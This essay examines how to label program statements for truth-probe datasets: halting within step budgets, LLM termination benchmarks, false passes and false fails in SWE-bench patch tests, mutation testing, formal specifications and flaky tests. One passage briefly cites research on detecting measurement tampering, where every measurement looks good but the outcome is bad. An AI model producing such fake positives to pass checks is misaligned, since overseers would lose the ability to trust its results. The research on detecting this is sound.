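Adding one more state puts a budget of this kind out of reach. Writing the current six-state record as a tower of twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) would need a tower whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. For some six-state machines, deciding whether they halt raises questions much like the Collatz conjecture. One of them, Antihydra, starts from 8 and repeatedly turns a number x into 3x/2 if x is even and (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. It halts only if the odd numbers at some point outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.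 Blanchard and colleagues estimate the probability that it ever halts at about 10^(−224,394,395), but nobody has proved that it doesn't. The label "never halts" is almost certainly right for Antihydra, but it would rest on a model of how the numbers behave.

Even without a proof, a long run is some evidence that a program won't halt. Calude and Stay illustrate this with a toy machine that has eight possible programs, six of which halt, the last at step 16. After step 5, six programs are still running, and four of them halt later. After step 15, three are still running, and only one halts later. More generally, they prove that for any small probability, one can compute a time after which a program that is still running has less than that probability of ever halting. But the theorem assumes a computable probability distribution over running times, and any such distribution makes very long times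 rare. A researcher can't use it to work out how many programs in a particular dataset would halt if they had more time.

### What counts as a step

A time limit in seconds is easy to set, but the label then depends on the computer and on what else it is running. A limit in execution steps gives the same label on any machine, provided the program behaves the same way each time.

The statement must define a step, because different definitions give different labels. f(27) makes 111 passes through its loop. Python executes four lines in each pass, plus the line that sets the counter to zero, the last check of the loop condition and the return line, for a total of 447. "f(27) halts within 200 steps" is therefore true if a step is a pass and false if it is an executed line. Turing machines have a natural unit, but Blanchard and colleagues still had to state that the step on which the machine halts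 is counted.

Python can call a counting function every time it executes a new line, but this slows the program down. Adding a counter inside each loop, as f already does, is faster. Neither method measures how much work a step involves. In Python, `sum(range(10**9))` is a single line but adds up a billion numbers. Researchers therefore usually also need a time limit. If a program reaches the time limit before using up its step budget, it is unknown whether it would have halted within that budget, so the researcher should discard the case instead of labelling it "false".

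Large budgets take longer to run mainly because each program that does not halt uses the whole budget. Suppose a sandbox executes 10 million steps per second and 5,000 of 10,000 programs do not halt within the budget. On one processor core, those 5,000 programs take about 8 minutes in total with a budget of one million steps and almost six days with a budget of one billion. Raising the budget can change some labels, but the earlier labels were correct for the smaller budget. Memory is also a constraint if the researcher records what happens at each step. When Meta's team prepared traces of solutions to programming contests for training *CWM*, they dropped traces with more than 10,000 executed lines or more than one megabyte of data.

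### Choosing a budget without giving the answer away

The simplest way to balance the labels is to run every program with a generous limit, record the number of steps each one takes, and set B near the median. For f with starting numbers from 1 to 30, a budget of 100 steps is enough for every run except f(27), so a probe that always answers "true" would be right 97% of the time. With a budget of 10 steps, 15 of the 30 runs halt in time.

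Balanced labels can still be easy to guess. Of the 15 starting numbers up to 15, ten reach 1 within 10 steps, while only five of the numbers from 16 to 30 do. A probe that only detects whether the number is 15 or less would therefore be right for 20 of the 30 statements, or 67%. Predicting that only even numbers halt in time would do equally well. Neither rule requires the model to know anything about the function.

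Varying the budget creates another problem, because the budget itself can help predict the label. Suppose only one of two statements is true, that f(27) halts within 100 steps or that it halts within 200. It must be the second, because a program that halts within 100 steps also halts within 200. Pairing two programs with two budgets, as with statements about outputs, does not solve this, since raising the budget can only change a label from false to true. It is safer to use the same budget throughout the dataset, or at least to check how well the budget alone predicts the label.

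The answer can also be obvious from the program's text. If one program contains `for i in range(50)` and another contains `for i in range(1000000)`, with one short line in each loop, anyone can see which halts within 1,000 steps. People judge such statements correctly, so the labels do not help choose between candidate features. Loops whose exit depends on a computed value, as in f, are more useful.

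Length is also a cue, because long programs may be more likely to exceed a budget, or more likely to halt if the short ones are mostly toy examples of infinite loops. One remedy is to make small changes that alter a program's behaviour but not its length. The previous section's mutated version of f, which replaces 3n + 1 with 3n − 1 for odd numbers, never returns when it starts from 7, but from 3 it goes through 8, 4 and 2 and reaches 1 in four steps. The original halts from both 3 and 7, so neither the program nor the starting number alone determines the label.

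The question is harder when the budget is close to the actual number of steps. A model needs only a rough estimate to judge that f(27) halts within 200 steps, but it needs almost the exact count to judge whether it halts within 110. A dataset with budgets at a range of distances from the actual count can show how precise the model's knowledge is. If the dataset includes only distant cases, a general sense that some programs are slow may be enough to answer correctly.

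### Language models and termination proofs

For the third statement, that a program halts on every input, researchers can use problems from the verification community. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025, part of an annual competition for software verification tools. The programs range from small synthetic examples to real-world code, with a median length of about 6,000 tokens. Many contain variables that can take any value, and the models must decide whether the program terminates for every possible value.

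Running the programs would not have answered that question, so the labels came from the competition, which supplies an expected verdict with each program. About 65.6% of the programs terminate. These labels do not require anyone to judge the models' answers, but they are only as reliable as the competition's verdicts.

A model that predicted non-termination also had to supply a witness, a description of an infinite run that software can check. The witness is a graph with program states as nodes and lines of code as edges, and it must contain a cycle that the program can enter and never leave. For example, a loop might run while i < 0 and add 1 to i unless i is −5. If i starts at −6, it becomes −5 and stays there, so a witness would show the path to −5 and then the loop back to the same state. If i starts at −4, it reaches 0 and the program stops. Sultan and colleagues checked the witnesses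 with an existing verification tool, UAutomizer, and required no proof for predictions of termination.

The competition's scoring penalises mistakes heavily. A correct "terminates" scores 2 points, and a correct "does not terminate" scores 1 if the witness is valid and 0 otherwise. "Unknown" also scores 0. Wrongly claiming that a program doesn't terminate loses 16 points, and wrongly claiming that it terminates loses 32. Sultan and colleagues scored each model both on a single answer per program and on ten answers per program, counting the ten as "unknown" unless all the definite verdicts agreed. The maximum score was 4,079.

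| System | Score, single answer | Score, ten answers | Correct "does not terminate" answers with a valid witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON (verification tool) | 3,685 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 40.7% |
| UAutomizer (verification tool) | 3,334 | – | – |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 24.8% |
| AProVE (verification tool) | 2,219 | – | – |
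| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 27.3% |

With ten answers, two general-purpose models from 2025 beat every specialised tool except PROTON, which had won the competition. The comparison is not entirely fair to either side. The tools had 15 minutes of processor time per program, while the models ran on different hardware and answered many times. But the competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, and Sultan and colleagues used only one.

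Much of the improvement from using ten answers came from withholding doubtful ones. Qwen3-32B gained 2,670 points and answered "unknown" for 23% of programs. The score is a poor measure of how often a model is right, because one false claim of termination cancels out 16 correct ones. GPT-5 was nearly always right, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.98 for terminating programs and 0.97 for the rest.

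Yet even GPT-5 gave a valid witness for only 41.4% of its correct claims of non-termination. Most of the failed graphs were well formed, but the validator rejected what they described. The models may have recognised that something was wrong without working out exactly where the program gets stuck, or they may have understood the loop but failed to express it in an awkward format. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When Sultan and colleagues asked instead for a simple condition on the inputs, such as "i ≤ −5", Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 87% right on the first attempt, compared with 80% for the graphs. However, this test used only 40 short programs, on which the models did well in both formats.

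Program length probably helps predict whether a program in this dataset halts. Among the programs that GPT-5 classified correctly, the terminating ones averaged 4,422 tokens and the non-terminating ones about 8,100. The non-terminating programs averaged 4,874 tokens where GPT-5 gave a valid witness and 10,356 where it did not. A probe trained on these labels could therefore do better than chance by detecting long programs. Sultan and colleagues did not test for this because they were not training probes.

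The programs are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, partly because scores fell as programs became longer. They also point out that renaming functions and variables made no difference, but they tested this on a separate, smaller benchmark of Python programs.

Meta's team introduced the benchmark HaltEval-prelim along with CWM. They took C programs with termination labels from SV-COMP and another collection, used Llama-3-70B to translate them into Python, and checked by hand that each translation preserved the label. This left 115 programs that terminate and 115 that do not. The model being tested must either answer that a program terminates on all inputs or give an input on which it runs forever. The team then runs the program on that input and accepts the answer if the run has not finished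 after five seconds.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.43 | 0.48 | – |

Always answering "terminates" would score 0.5, and models that answered directly did no better. But the test requires them to name an input, which makes it harder than a yes/no question and may explain why some scores are below 0.5. As with program outputs, a probe on a bare statement may therefore find little, even in a model that scores 0.94 after reasoning.

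The label does not depend on the five-second timeout. If a program is labelled as terminating, the model gets no credit for claiming otherwise, even when the run exceeds the time limit. Meta's team gives the example of a program that would stop after 7.5 million years. But the timeout can still cause a wrong answer to be accepted when a program runs forever on some input. If the model names a different input, on which the program takes ten seconds, the run exceeds the limit and the answer counts as correct. Scores can therefore be higher than a perfect checker would give, but never lower. The team suggested replacing the timeout with logical proofs of termination and non-termination.

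The team also warned against reading much into the 0.94, which they had not expected. The programs are small and self-contained, while real bugs occur in large codebases. Real software also typically has hundreds or thousands of loops that terminate for every one that doesn't. If a model that recognises 94% of both kinds examined 1,000 loops that terminate and one that doesn't, it would probably find the infinite loop but would also raise about 60 false alarms.

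## Labelling whether a patch passes its tests, and how far that is from being correct

Running the test suite is enough to label the statement "this patch passes its tests", where a patch is a set of edits to existing code. Researchers usually care more about the statement "this patch is correct", meaning that it does what the person who asked for it wanted and breaks nothing else. Test results are only evidence of correctness, because an incorrect program can pass its whole test suite (a false pass) and a correct program can be rejected by its test suite (a false fail). Audits from 2025 and 2026 found many of both in the most widely used collections of patch-writing tasks.

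### How SWE-bench labels a patch

SWE-bench (2023) is a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers have resolved. The task includes the issue text, the code before the fix, the developers' fix (the reference patch) and the tests they added or changed with it. A model must write a patch from the issue and the old code, without seeing the tests or the reference patch.

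OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two groups of tests that determine the label. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, and catch patches that break something else.

Suppose someone files an issue asking for the halving-and-tripling function f to count every number in the sequence, including both ends, so that f(27) returns 112 instead of 111. A fail-to-pass test could check that f(27) equals 112, and a pass-to-pass test could check that f("7") still raises a TypeError. A patch that starts the counter at 1 instead of 0 passes both tests.

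The tests run in a container, an isolated software environment with fixed versions of Python and the libraries the project needs. The evaluation script sets up the old code there, applies the model's patch, updates the test files with the developers' changes, and runs those files. It then reads each test's result from the log. The label is "true" if every test in both groups passed and "false" otherwise.

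Even this simple label can be wrong if the script parses the log incorrectly. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task from the web framework Django in which the log entry for one test ran over two lines, and the script recorded "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Such errors affected the test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that OpenAI released in 2024, and caused 79 incorrect patches to be counted as passing.

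OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because some of the original tasks had unfair tests or vague descriptions. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. The audits also cover SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 of the original tasks, and SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages.

### A false pass in one line

Here is a function that should add two numbers:

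```python
def add(x, y):
    return 2 * x
```

Suppose a function add(x, y) returns 2 * x, and its test suite checks that add(1, 1) equals 2 and add(2, 2) equals 4. Both tests pass, because doubling x gives the right sum whenever x and y are equal. But add(2, 3) returns 4 instead of 5, so the function passes its tests without correctly adding two numbers.

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) treat test results as an imperfect measurement of whether a function always behaves as intended. They call a case a "fake positive" when every measurement looks good but the outcome is bad, and they built datasets for training models to detect such cases.

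### Why tests miss mistakes

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for strengthening the tests in SWE-bench, distinguishes two causes of false passes. Either no test runs the faulty code, or a test runs it but still passes.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, give examples of the first cause. One patch for SymPy, a mathematics library, tried to catch a type of error that it had never defined. The program would have crashed on reaching that line, but none of the tests reached it. Another patch, for Django, encoded session data in a way that was incompatible with the existing decoding function. The developers had a test that revealed this, but SWE-bench did not run it because it was in a file that they hadn't changed.

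An example of the second cause also comes from Django. The issue asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. Django has to pass the password as a string, so the reference patch converts it first. The only test used a password that was already a string. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that left out the conversion and still passed, even though the test ran the relevant line in each of them.

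Line coverage, the share of lines that run during testing, can reveal the first cause but not the second. The function `add` has a one-line body, so either of its tests alone gives 100% coverage. Coverage also doesn't measure what a test checks. A test that calls `add(2, 3)` and checks only that the result is a number runs the whole function on an input that could reveal the bug, but still passes. Finally, coverage counts only lines that exist, so it can't show that a patch lacks the code it needs to handle empty lists.

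The SWE-ABS experiments suggest that the second cause matters more in practice, at least once a project has reasonable tests. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write new tests for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For 190 tasks, the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed before. Adding tests for the lines near the patch that were still uncovered raised this to 198 tasks, and then adding tests aimed at plausible but wrong patches raised it to 251. The order of these steps affects the comparison, because the first batch of new tests may already have covered most of the missing lines.

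### What n passing tests can show

If we draw tests at random, we can calculate how much confidence they justify. Suppose a program gives the wrong result on a fraction p of inputs. A randomly drawn test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If all n tests did pass, we can rule out any value of p that would have made this very unlikely. With 5% as the limit for "very unlikely", the largest value we cannot rule out satisfies

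(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 passing tests, we can be 95% confident that the program fails on less than about 1% of inputs. After 3,000, the limit is about 0.1%. After ten, the limit is 30% by the approximation and 26% by the exact formula, so ten passing tests can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a program that fails on a quarter of all inputs.

The 95% is how often the procedure catches bad programs, not the probability that a particular program is good. If a researcher runs 300 random tests on each of 1,000 programs that each fail on 1% of inputs, about 49 of the programs will pass every test. If the dataset contains few correct programs, those 49 could make up most of the programs labelled "correct".

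The bound also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. If x and y are random whole numbers from 0 to 9, `add` is wrong for 90 of the 100 possible pairs, and two random tests would both pass only 1% of the time. But if every test uses two equal numbers, all of them will pass. After a thousand such tests, we could correctly conclude that the function fails on less than 0.3% of pairs of equal numbers, though we would know nothing about the other pairs.

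Developers pick test cases that they expect to cause trouble, so ten of their tests may catch more mistakes than a hundred random ones. The 3/n bound does not apply to these tests, though, because they aren't chosen at random. Random tests can't show that a program is strictly correct, because it may fail on only one input in a million. A researcher who has only random tests can still label a weaker statement, such as "this function fails on less than 1% of the inputs from this generator". With enough tests, these labels will be reliable for programs whose failure rate is far from 1%.

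### How many passing patches are wrong?

The problem of incorrect patches passing their tests is older than language models. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 84 patches from automatic repair tools, which found that only 11 were correct although all 84 had passed their tests.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how much weak tests had inflated language models' scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions. Each function had 9.6 tests on average. Their system, EvalPlus, raised the average to 764.1. The largest drop in pass rate among the 26 models tested was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had at each function. Two open models that had seemed no better than ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on the expanded set.

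ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a Python type that doesn't preserve order. The original tests missed the mistake because the numbers happened to come out in the right order, but the lists [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] exposed it. A careful selection of about 16 tests per function worked almost as well as all 764.

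Patches to large projects are harder to check than short functions, and the audits of SWE-bench have produced very different figures:

| Audit | Passing patches examined | Rejected | Share | Reason for rejecting a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all of the developers' tests | 877 | 68 | 7.8% | Fails a test that the reference patch passes |
| Wang and colleagues, generated tests | 877 | 260 | 29.6% | Behaves differently from the reference patch |
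| UTBoost, Lite | 599, from 23 tasks with weak tests | 170 | 28.4% | Fails a new test that the reference patch passes |
| UTBoost, Verified | 584, from 26 tasks with weak tests | 92 | 15.8% | Fails a new test that the reference patch passes |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 2,184 | 19.8% | Fails a strengthened test suite |
| SWE-Proof | 425 | 134 | 31.5% | Behaves differently from the reference patch |

Wang and colleagues first took patches that three tools had written for SWE-bench Verified and ran all of each project's test files on them, including those that SWE-bench leaves out. They excluded tests whose results changed between runs, as well as patches that only broke code style rules. The 68 patches that still failed are the least disputable false passes in the table, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests.

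Next, they used GPT-4o-mini to write tests that would pass with the reference patch and fail with the model's patch, or the reverse. They found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches. A difference in behaviour doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, so they inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. One of the undecided patches fixed an error in saving figures in Matplotlib, a plotting library. After someone loads a saved figure, its `canvas` attribute is empty with the model's patch but available with the reference patch. The issue doesn't specify which should happen. Counting only patches that are certainly wrong, Wang and colleagues estimated that 11.0% of the passing patches were incorrect.

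The UTBoost figures look much higher because they cover only tasks whose tests turned out to be weak. Yu and colleagues generated new tests with GPT-4o, identified 26 such tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and found that 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks were wrong. The 584 excludes patches for the other 474 tasks. The SWE-ABS study later ran the UTBoost tests on all 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading coding agents, and 105 of them failed, or about 1%.

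The SWE-ABS tests rejected 2,184 of the same patches, or 19.8%. The difference between 1% and 20% comes entirely from the tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of the rejections may be unfair. Yu and colleagues found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks demanded details specific to the reference patch, and they corrected these tests before arriving at 19.8%. If we leave out those 53 tasks instead, 1,683 rejections remain, or 15.2% of all 11,041 patches.

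The last row needs a correction. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 85.0% passed the tests. A language model then looked for inputs on which each passing patch behaved differently from the reference patch, and 58.2% of the 500 passed this audit too. Ma and colleagues describe the drop of 26.8 percentage points as 26.8% of the passing patches, but their pass rates imply that 134 of the 425 passing patches failed the audit, which is 31.5%.

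This 31.5% is best compared with the 29.6% from the generated tests of Wang and colleagues, because both count differences from the reference patch. Their 11.0% estimate isn't comparable because it counts only patches that are certainly wrong. The two audits used different models and different ways of looking for differences, so the similarity between their results may be a coincidence.

For patches from 2024 and 2025, the evidence best supports a false-pass rate between one in ten and one in five. The rate for newer models' patches could be higher or lower, because stronger models make fewer mistakes but their mistakes may be harder for tests to catch.

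### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. In 59.4% of these tasks, faults in the tests or the description made the task extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch did not need. One issue asked for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show type hints in its diagrams. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs.

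In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description never mentioned. For example, one SymPy change fixed three problems with a function, and its tests covered all three. The task description mentioned only one of them, so a patch that correctly fixed only that problem failed.

These percentages apply only to tasks that a strong model had struggled with, and faulty tests are one reason a model would struggle, so they can't be extended to the whole benchmark. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500, which would be a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

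False fails of this kind are a particular problem for a truth probe. The issue and the patch don't show that the tests will look for `get_annotation`, so a model that hasn't seen the tests can't infer that a patch without it will fail, but it may remember the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from Django's release notes. A probe trained on such labels could learn to detect whether a patch resembles the published fix. Researchers should therefore remove tasks whose tests depend on unstated details, even if they only want to label the statement "this patch passes its tests".

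OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later audited that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as potentially broken. Investigator agents that could run the code and tests then examined the flagged tasks. A researcher made the final judgement and classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

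OpenAI counted tasks as "broken" for problems that cause false passes as well as false fails. Overly strict tests and descriptions that mislead or leave out requirements cause correct or reasonable patches to fail. Tests that check too little cause false passes, and were the main problem in 4.1% of the 731 tasks according to the agents' review and in 9.4% according to the engineers.

The audit probably missed many more false passes, because part of its evidence came from models' failed attempts, and a false pass doesn't produce a failure to investigate. When Yu and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the agents' pass rates fell by 16.46 percentage points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. All 150 tasks had at least one passing patch, so they aren't a random sample of the benchmark.

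### Generating more tests

The easiest way to reduce false passes is to run all of the developers' existing tests, which is how Wang and colleagues caught the 68 patches. The researcher should first leave out tests that check only code style, and should rerun any test that fails in case it is unreliable.

Additional tests need both inputs and expected results. Inputs are easy to produce in large numbers. EvalPlus prompts ChatGPT for a few dozen interesting inputs for each function, then makes many small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The expected results usually come from a reference program. If the program under test and the reference program give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong.

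The reference program can itself be wrong. Liu and colleagues found mistakes in some of HumanEval's reference solutions. Some test inputs are also invalid. For example, a function meant only for positive numbers has no correct output for −3. EvalPlus therefore adds explicit conditions to each function, such as n > 0, and discards inputs that violate them.

Generating tests is much harder for a large project, where a test may need a database or a particular configuration to run. Wang and colleagues tried two existing test generators on 133 patches from SWE-bench Verified. Pynguin produced tests for 3 of the patches and CoverUp for 40, and none of these tests revealed a difference from the reference patch. Their tool, PatchDiff, revealed a difference for 56 of the 133. It records which functions call which while the developers' tests run, and uses this to find the functions that the patch affects.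 It then gives a language model the code of both patches and examples of how the tests call those functions.

### Testing the tests with mutants

Generated tests can still be too loose, and mutation can show how loose they are. A researcher makes many slightly broken copies of a correct program and runs the tests on each copy. A copy that passes, called a surviving mutant, shows that the tests would miss that kind of mistake. Here are some mutants of a correct `add` function, with the results of the two original tests and of a third one:

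| Function body | add(1, 1) should be 2 | add(2, 2) should be 4 | add(2, 3) should be 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y (correct) | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| x − y | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| x * y | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| x + x | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| y + y | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The two original tests catch the mutants that subtract or multiply, but miss the two that double one of the numbers. The missing test is therefore one with two different numbers, and this third test catches all four mutants. Line coverage would not have revealed the gap, because it was already 100%.

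Changes to one symbol do not resemble most of the mistakes in real patches. Yu and colleagues therefore had a language model write wrong versions of the reference patch that still passed the original tests. Three language models voted on whether each version was relevant to the issue and whether it behaved the same as the reference patch. The system added a test when a version that behaved differently passed the strengthened tests, and loosened the tests when a version that behaved the same failed them.

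This method can reduce both false passes and false fails, but it relies on the models' votes. It also did not prevent the over-strict tests that Yu and colleagues found in 53 tasks. The new tests target mistakes suggested by a language model, so a patch with a different kind of mistake may still pass.

When a patch must pass every test, each extra test can catch another wrong patch, but it can also reject a correct one if it checks something the issue doesn't require. A hundred more tests for `add` with different pairs of numbers won't reject a correct patch, because each pair has only one right answer. A test that checks the exact wording of an error message may do so if the issue doesn't specify that wording.

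### When the reference patch is only one right answer

Any method that takes expected results from a reference patch treats the developers' choices as requirements. Wang and colleagues judged four patches correct although they behaved differently from the reference patch. Two differed only because the reference patch included a change unrelated to the issue, and the other two differed only on inputs for which the software has no defined behaviour.

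The 51 undecided patches are a deeper problem. More tests would not settle whether `canvas` should be available after loading a figure, because the issue doesn't specify it. The developers may have had a preference, but someone reading only the issue and the patch can't know it. In such a case, "this patch is correct" has no clear truth value, so we shouldn't expect a probe to find one.

A researcher could label a patch "correct" if it passes every available test and shows no difference from the reference patch, label it "incorrect" if it violates a clear requirement, and leave the rest out of the dataset. This gives cleaner labels but removes many of the cases on which reasonable people disagree, so the remaining incorrect patches may be easier to recognise than incorrect patches in general.

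### Formal specifications

A formal specification defines, in a precise language, the conditions a program's result must meet for every allowed input. Software can check a proof that the program meets the specification, so the label no longer depends on which inputs someone tested.

Ma and colleagues wrote specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with the help of language models. In one task, a Matplotlib histogram is partly cut off because the program calculates the plot's bounds from a simplified set of points. The specification requires that the bounding box contain every point and that each of its four sides touch at least one of them. Without the second condition, a program could satisfy the specification by always returning an enormous box.

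Before accepting a specification, the system checks that the fixed code satisfies it and that the old, faulty code does not. It also mutates the correct code, making small changes that should cause the proof to fail. If a mutant still satisfies the specification, the specification is too weak.

The resulting guarantee has three gaps. First, no proof can show that the specification matches what the issue's writer wanted. Second, Ma and colleagues did not verify every function that the new code calls. They wrote down assumptions about unchanged functions and tested these assumptions on many inputs instead of proving them. Third, the proof covers a version of the patch in a language that the verification tool can handle, while the project runs ordinary Python. The system compares the two versions on at least 100,000 generated inputs, and language models check that they correspond. Ma and colleagues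 describe the result as audited evidence, not a proof that the Python patch is correct.

They also built specifications for 242 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Another 22 failed with all three verification tools they used. Most of these patches only rename or move code, so a specification has no change in results to describe.

The system had access to the reference patch and the tests while it wrote the specifications. Without them, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote specifications that passed the audit only 56% of the time. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that a specification described some of the required behaviour correctly and left out the rest. For example, if a fix needs changes to the functions for both saving and loading a file but the specification covers only saving, a patch that gets loading wrong could still pass formal verification, because the proof covers only the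 specified behaviour.

When Ma and colleagues gave the model a correct specification, the share of patches that passed SWE-bench's tests rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. Asking the model to write its own specification first made almost no difference. Knowing exactly what the program should do seems to have been the harder part of many tasks. A little under a third of the gain came from the specification revealing which functions needed changes.

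A verification tool may fail to prove that a correct program is correct because the program is too complicated or the tool runs out of time. A researcher can label verified programs "correct", subject to the gaps above, but needs an input that produces a wrong result to label a program "incorrect".

### Where a test run can settle correctness

Some functions can be tested on every input. A function of two whole numbers from 0 to 255 has 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can run them all in about a second. If every result matches that of a trusted program, the function has no mistakes on that range, and the 3/n bound is unnecessary because no input is untested.

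The function might be so heavily optimised that almost nobody could follow it, while the trusted program is slow and simple enough for anyone to check. People would often misjudge such functions, which makes them more useful than `add` for choosing between candidate features. However, they are small and self-contained, unlike the patches in SWE-bench, so a probe that works on them may not work on changes to a large project.

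## Nondeterministic programs and flaky tests

One run is enough to label a statement only if other runs would give the same result. The call `f(random.randint(1, 30))` applies the halving-and-tripling function to a random whole number from 1 to 30. Fifteen of those numbers reach 1 within ten steps, so the call returns ten or less about half the time. The label for "this call returns at most 10" therefore depends on which run the researcher records. Flaky tests, which can both pass and fail on unchanged code, cause the same problem. A single flaky failure can change the label of a correct patch from true to false.

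### Why the same code can give different results

Researchers can remove most causes of varying results by fixing some part of the environment. Several of the examples below come from *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues, 2021).

| Cause | Example | Can a researcher fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed (the number that starts a random sequence) | A test shuffles a deck and fails if the same card is still on top, which happens about 2% of the time with 50 cards | Yes, by setting the seed |
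| Order of sets | `list({"a", "b"})` can return either order, because Python by default arranges text in a set differently in each run | Yes, by setting Python's hash seed |
| Clock | A test schedules a job every five minutes and requires at least one second before the next start, so it fails about once in 300 runs | Yes, by replacing the clock with a fixed time |
| Network | A test looks up an address online and gets no reply within ten seconds | Partly, by blocking the network and replaying recorded replies |
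| Thread timing | Two parts of a program change the same variable, and the result depends on which finishes first | Rarely; repeated runs give an average |
| Order of addition on parallel hardware | Adding the same numbers in a different order changes the last digits of the sum | Sometimes, with a slower mode that fixes the order |
| Unpinned dependencies | A script installs the newest version of a library, which changes next month | Yes, by storing exact versions in a container |
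| Memory and time limits | A test takes 201.15 milliseconds and the limit is 200 | Partly, with generous limits or by counting steps instead of seconds |

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result because it rounds after each operation. In Python, (10.0\*\*16 + 1) − 10.0\*\*16 gives 0, while (10.0\*\*16 − 10.0\*\*16) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor adds many parts of a list at once and may combine the partial sums in a different order each time. Gruber and colleagues point out that floating-point arithmetic in ordinary Python always gives the same result, so this cause of nondeterminism matters mainly for parallel programs.

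Thread timing is harder to control because the operating system decides when each thread runs, based on what else the computer is doing. Luo, Hariri and colleagues, in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, describe a test of HBase, a database, that started a server, waited two seconds and then checked that the server was online. On a busy machine the server sometimes took longer. The developers removed the flakiness by making the test wait until the server responded, for up to 180 seconds. A researcher who labels thousands of patches can't rewrite every such test, and will usually have to average over several runs.

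### How common flaky tests are

Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that about 1.5% of Google's test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test.

A year later, *Where do our flaky tests come from?* (Listfield, 2017) reported that about 63,000 of 4.2 million tests, or 1.5%, were flaky in one week. The lower share probably reflects the short period, since a test that fails once a month will usually look stable for a week. The share rose with test size, from 0.5% of small tests to 1.6% of medium tests and 14% of large tests. Patches to large projects are therefore more exposed to flaky tests than short functions are.

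Luo and colleagues (2014) studied how developers repair flaky tests. They searched the change history of the Apache Software Foundation's projects for messages containing "intermit" or "flak", and inspected 201 changes that probably fixed a flaky test. They identified the cause for 161. In 74 of these, the test did not wait properly for something it had started, as in the HBase example. Another 32 fixed other thread-timing problems, and 19 fixed tests that depended on the order in which they ran.

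Luo and colleagues also found that 24% of the fixes changed the code under test, and that 94% of those changes fixed a real bug. A flaky result can therefore be a sign of an intermittent bug in the program.

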